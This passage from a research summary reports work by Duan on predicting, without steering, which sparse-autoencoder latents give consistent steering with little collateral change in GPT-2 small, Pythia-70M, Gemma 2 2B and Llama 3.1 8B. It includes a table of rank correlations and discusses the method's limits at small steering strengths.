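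The other was collateral change, the number of latents at a later layer whose values moved by more than 0.05.

The predictors can be measured without steering the model. They include how close a latent's decoder direction is to those of other latents, how often and how strongly the latent is active, which other latents are active at the same time, and how much its direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the model's output. Duan fitted a linear model to most of the latents and used it to predict the ranking of the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values when the linear model uses all the predictors except activation strength.

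| Model | Consistency | Collateral change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.396 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.631 |

These predictions were better than those based on frequency alone in every model, but the improvement was smallest in Gemma 2. With a version of consistency that ignores whether the change goes forwards or backwards, the correlation for Gemma was only 0.028. The best single predictor in GPT-2 was how crowded the decoder directions were. In Llama it was the direct effect on token scores, and in Gemma it was the length of the encoder row.

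Duan then used the predictions to choose latents and steered with them on new passages. In Llama, the latents with the best predictions caused 26 per cent less collateral change, relative to the size of their effect, than those with the worst. In Gemma 2 the difference was only 4 per cent, and the latents with the best predictions were, if anything, less consistent. That benefit is too small to be a good reason to trust the screening on Gemma 2.

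Duan also used very small steps, adding each direction at a strength of 1, a tiny fraction of the activation norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the Gemma 2 2B chat model. Edits that visibly change Gemma's answers are often a hundred times as strong, and their side effects may follow a different pattern. Removal also differs from Duan's steering because ablation acts only where a latent is already active, while Duan steered on passages both with and without the latent.

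The useful predictors vary between models, so someone working with Qwen2.5 would first have to measure the side effects of a few hundred latents to fit new predictors. That could be worthwhile for choosing among thousands of candidate latents, but with a shortlist of ten or twenty, testing each one directly is quicker.
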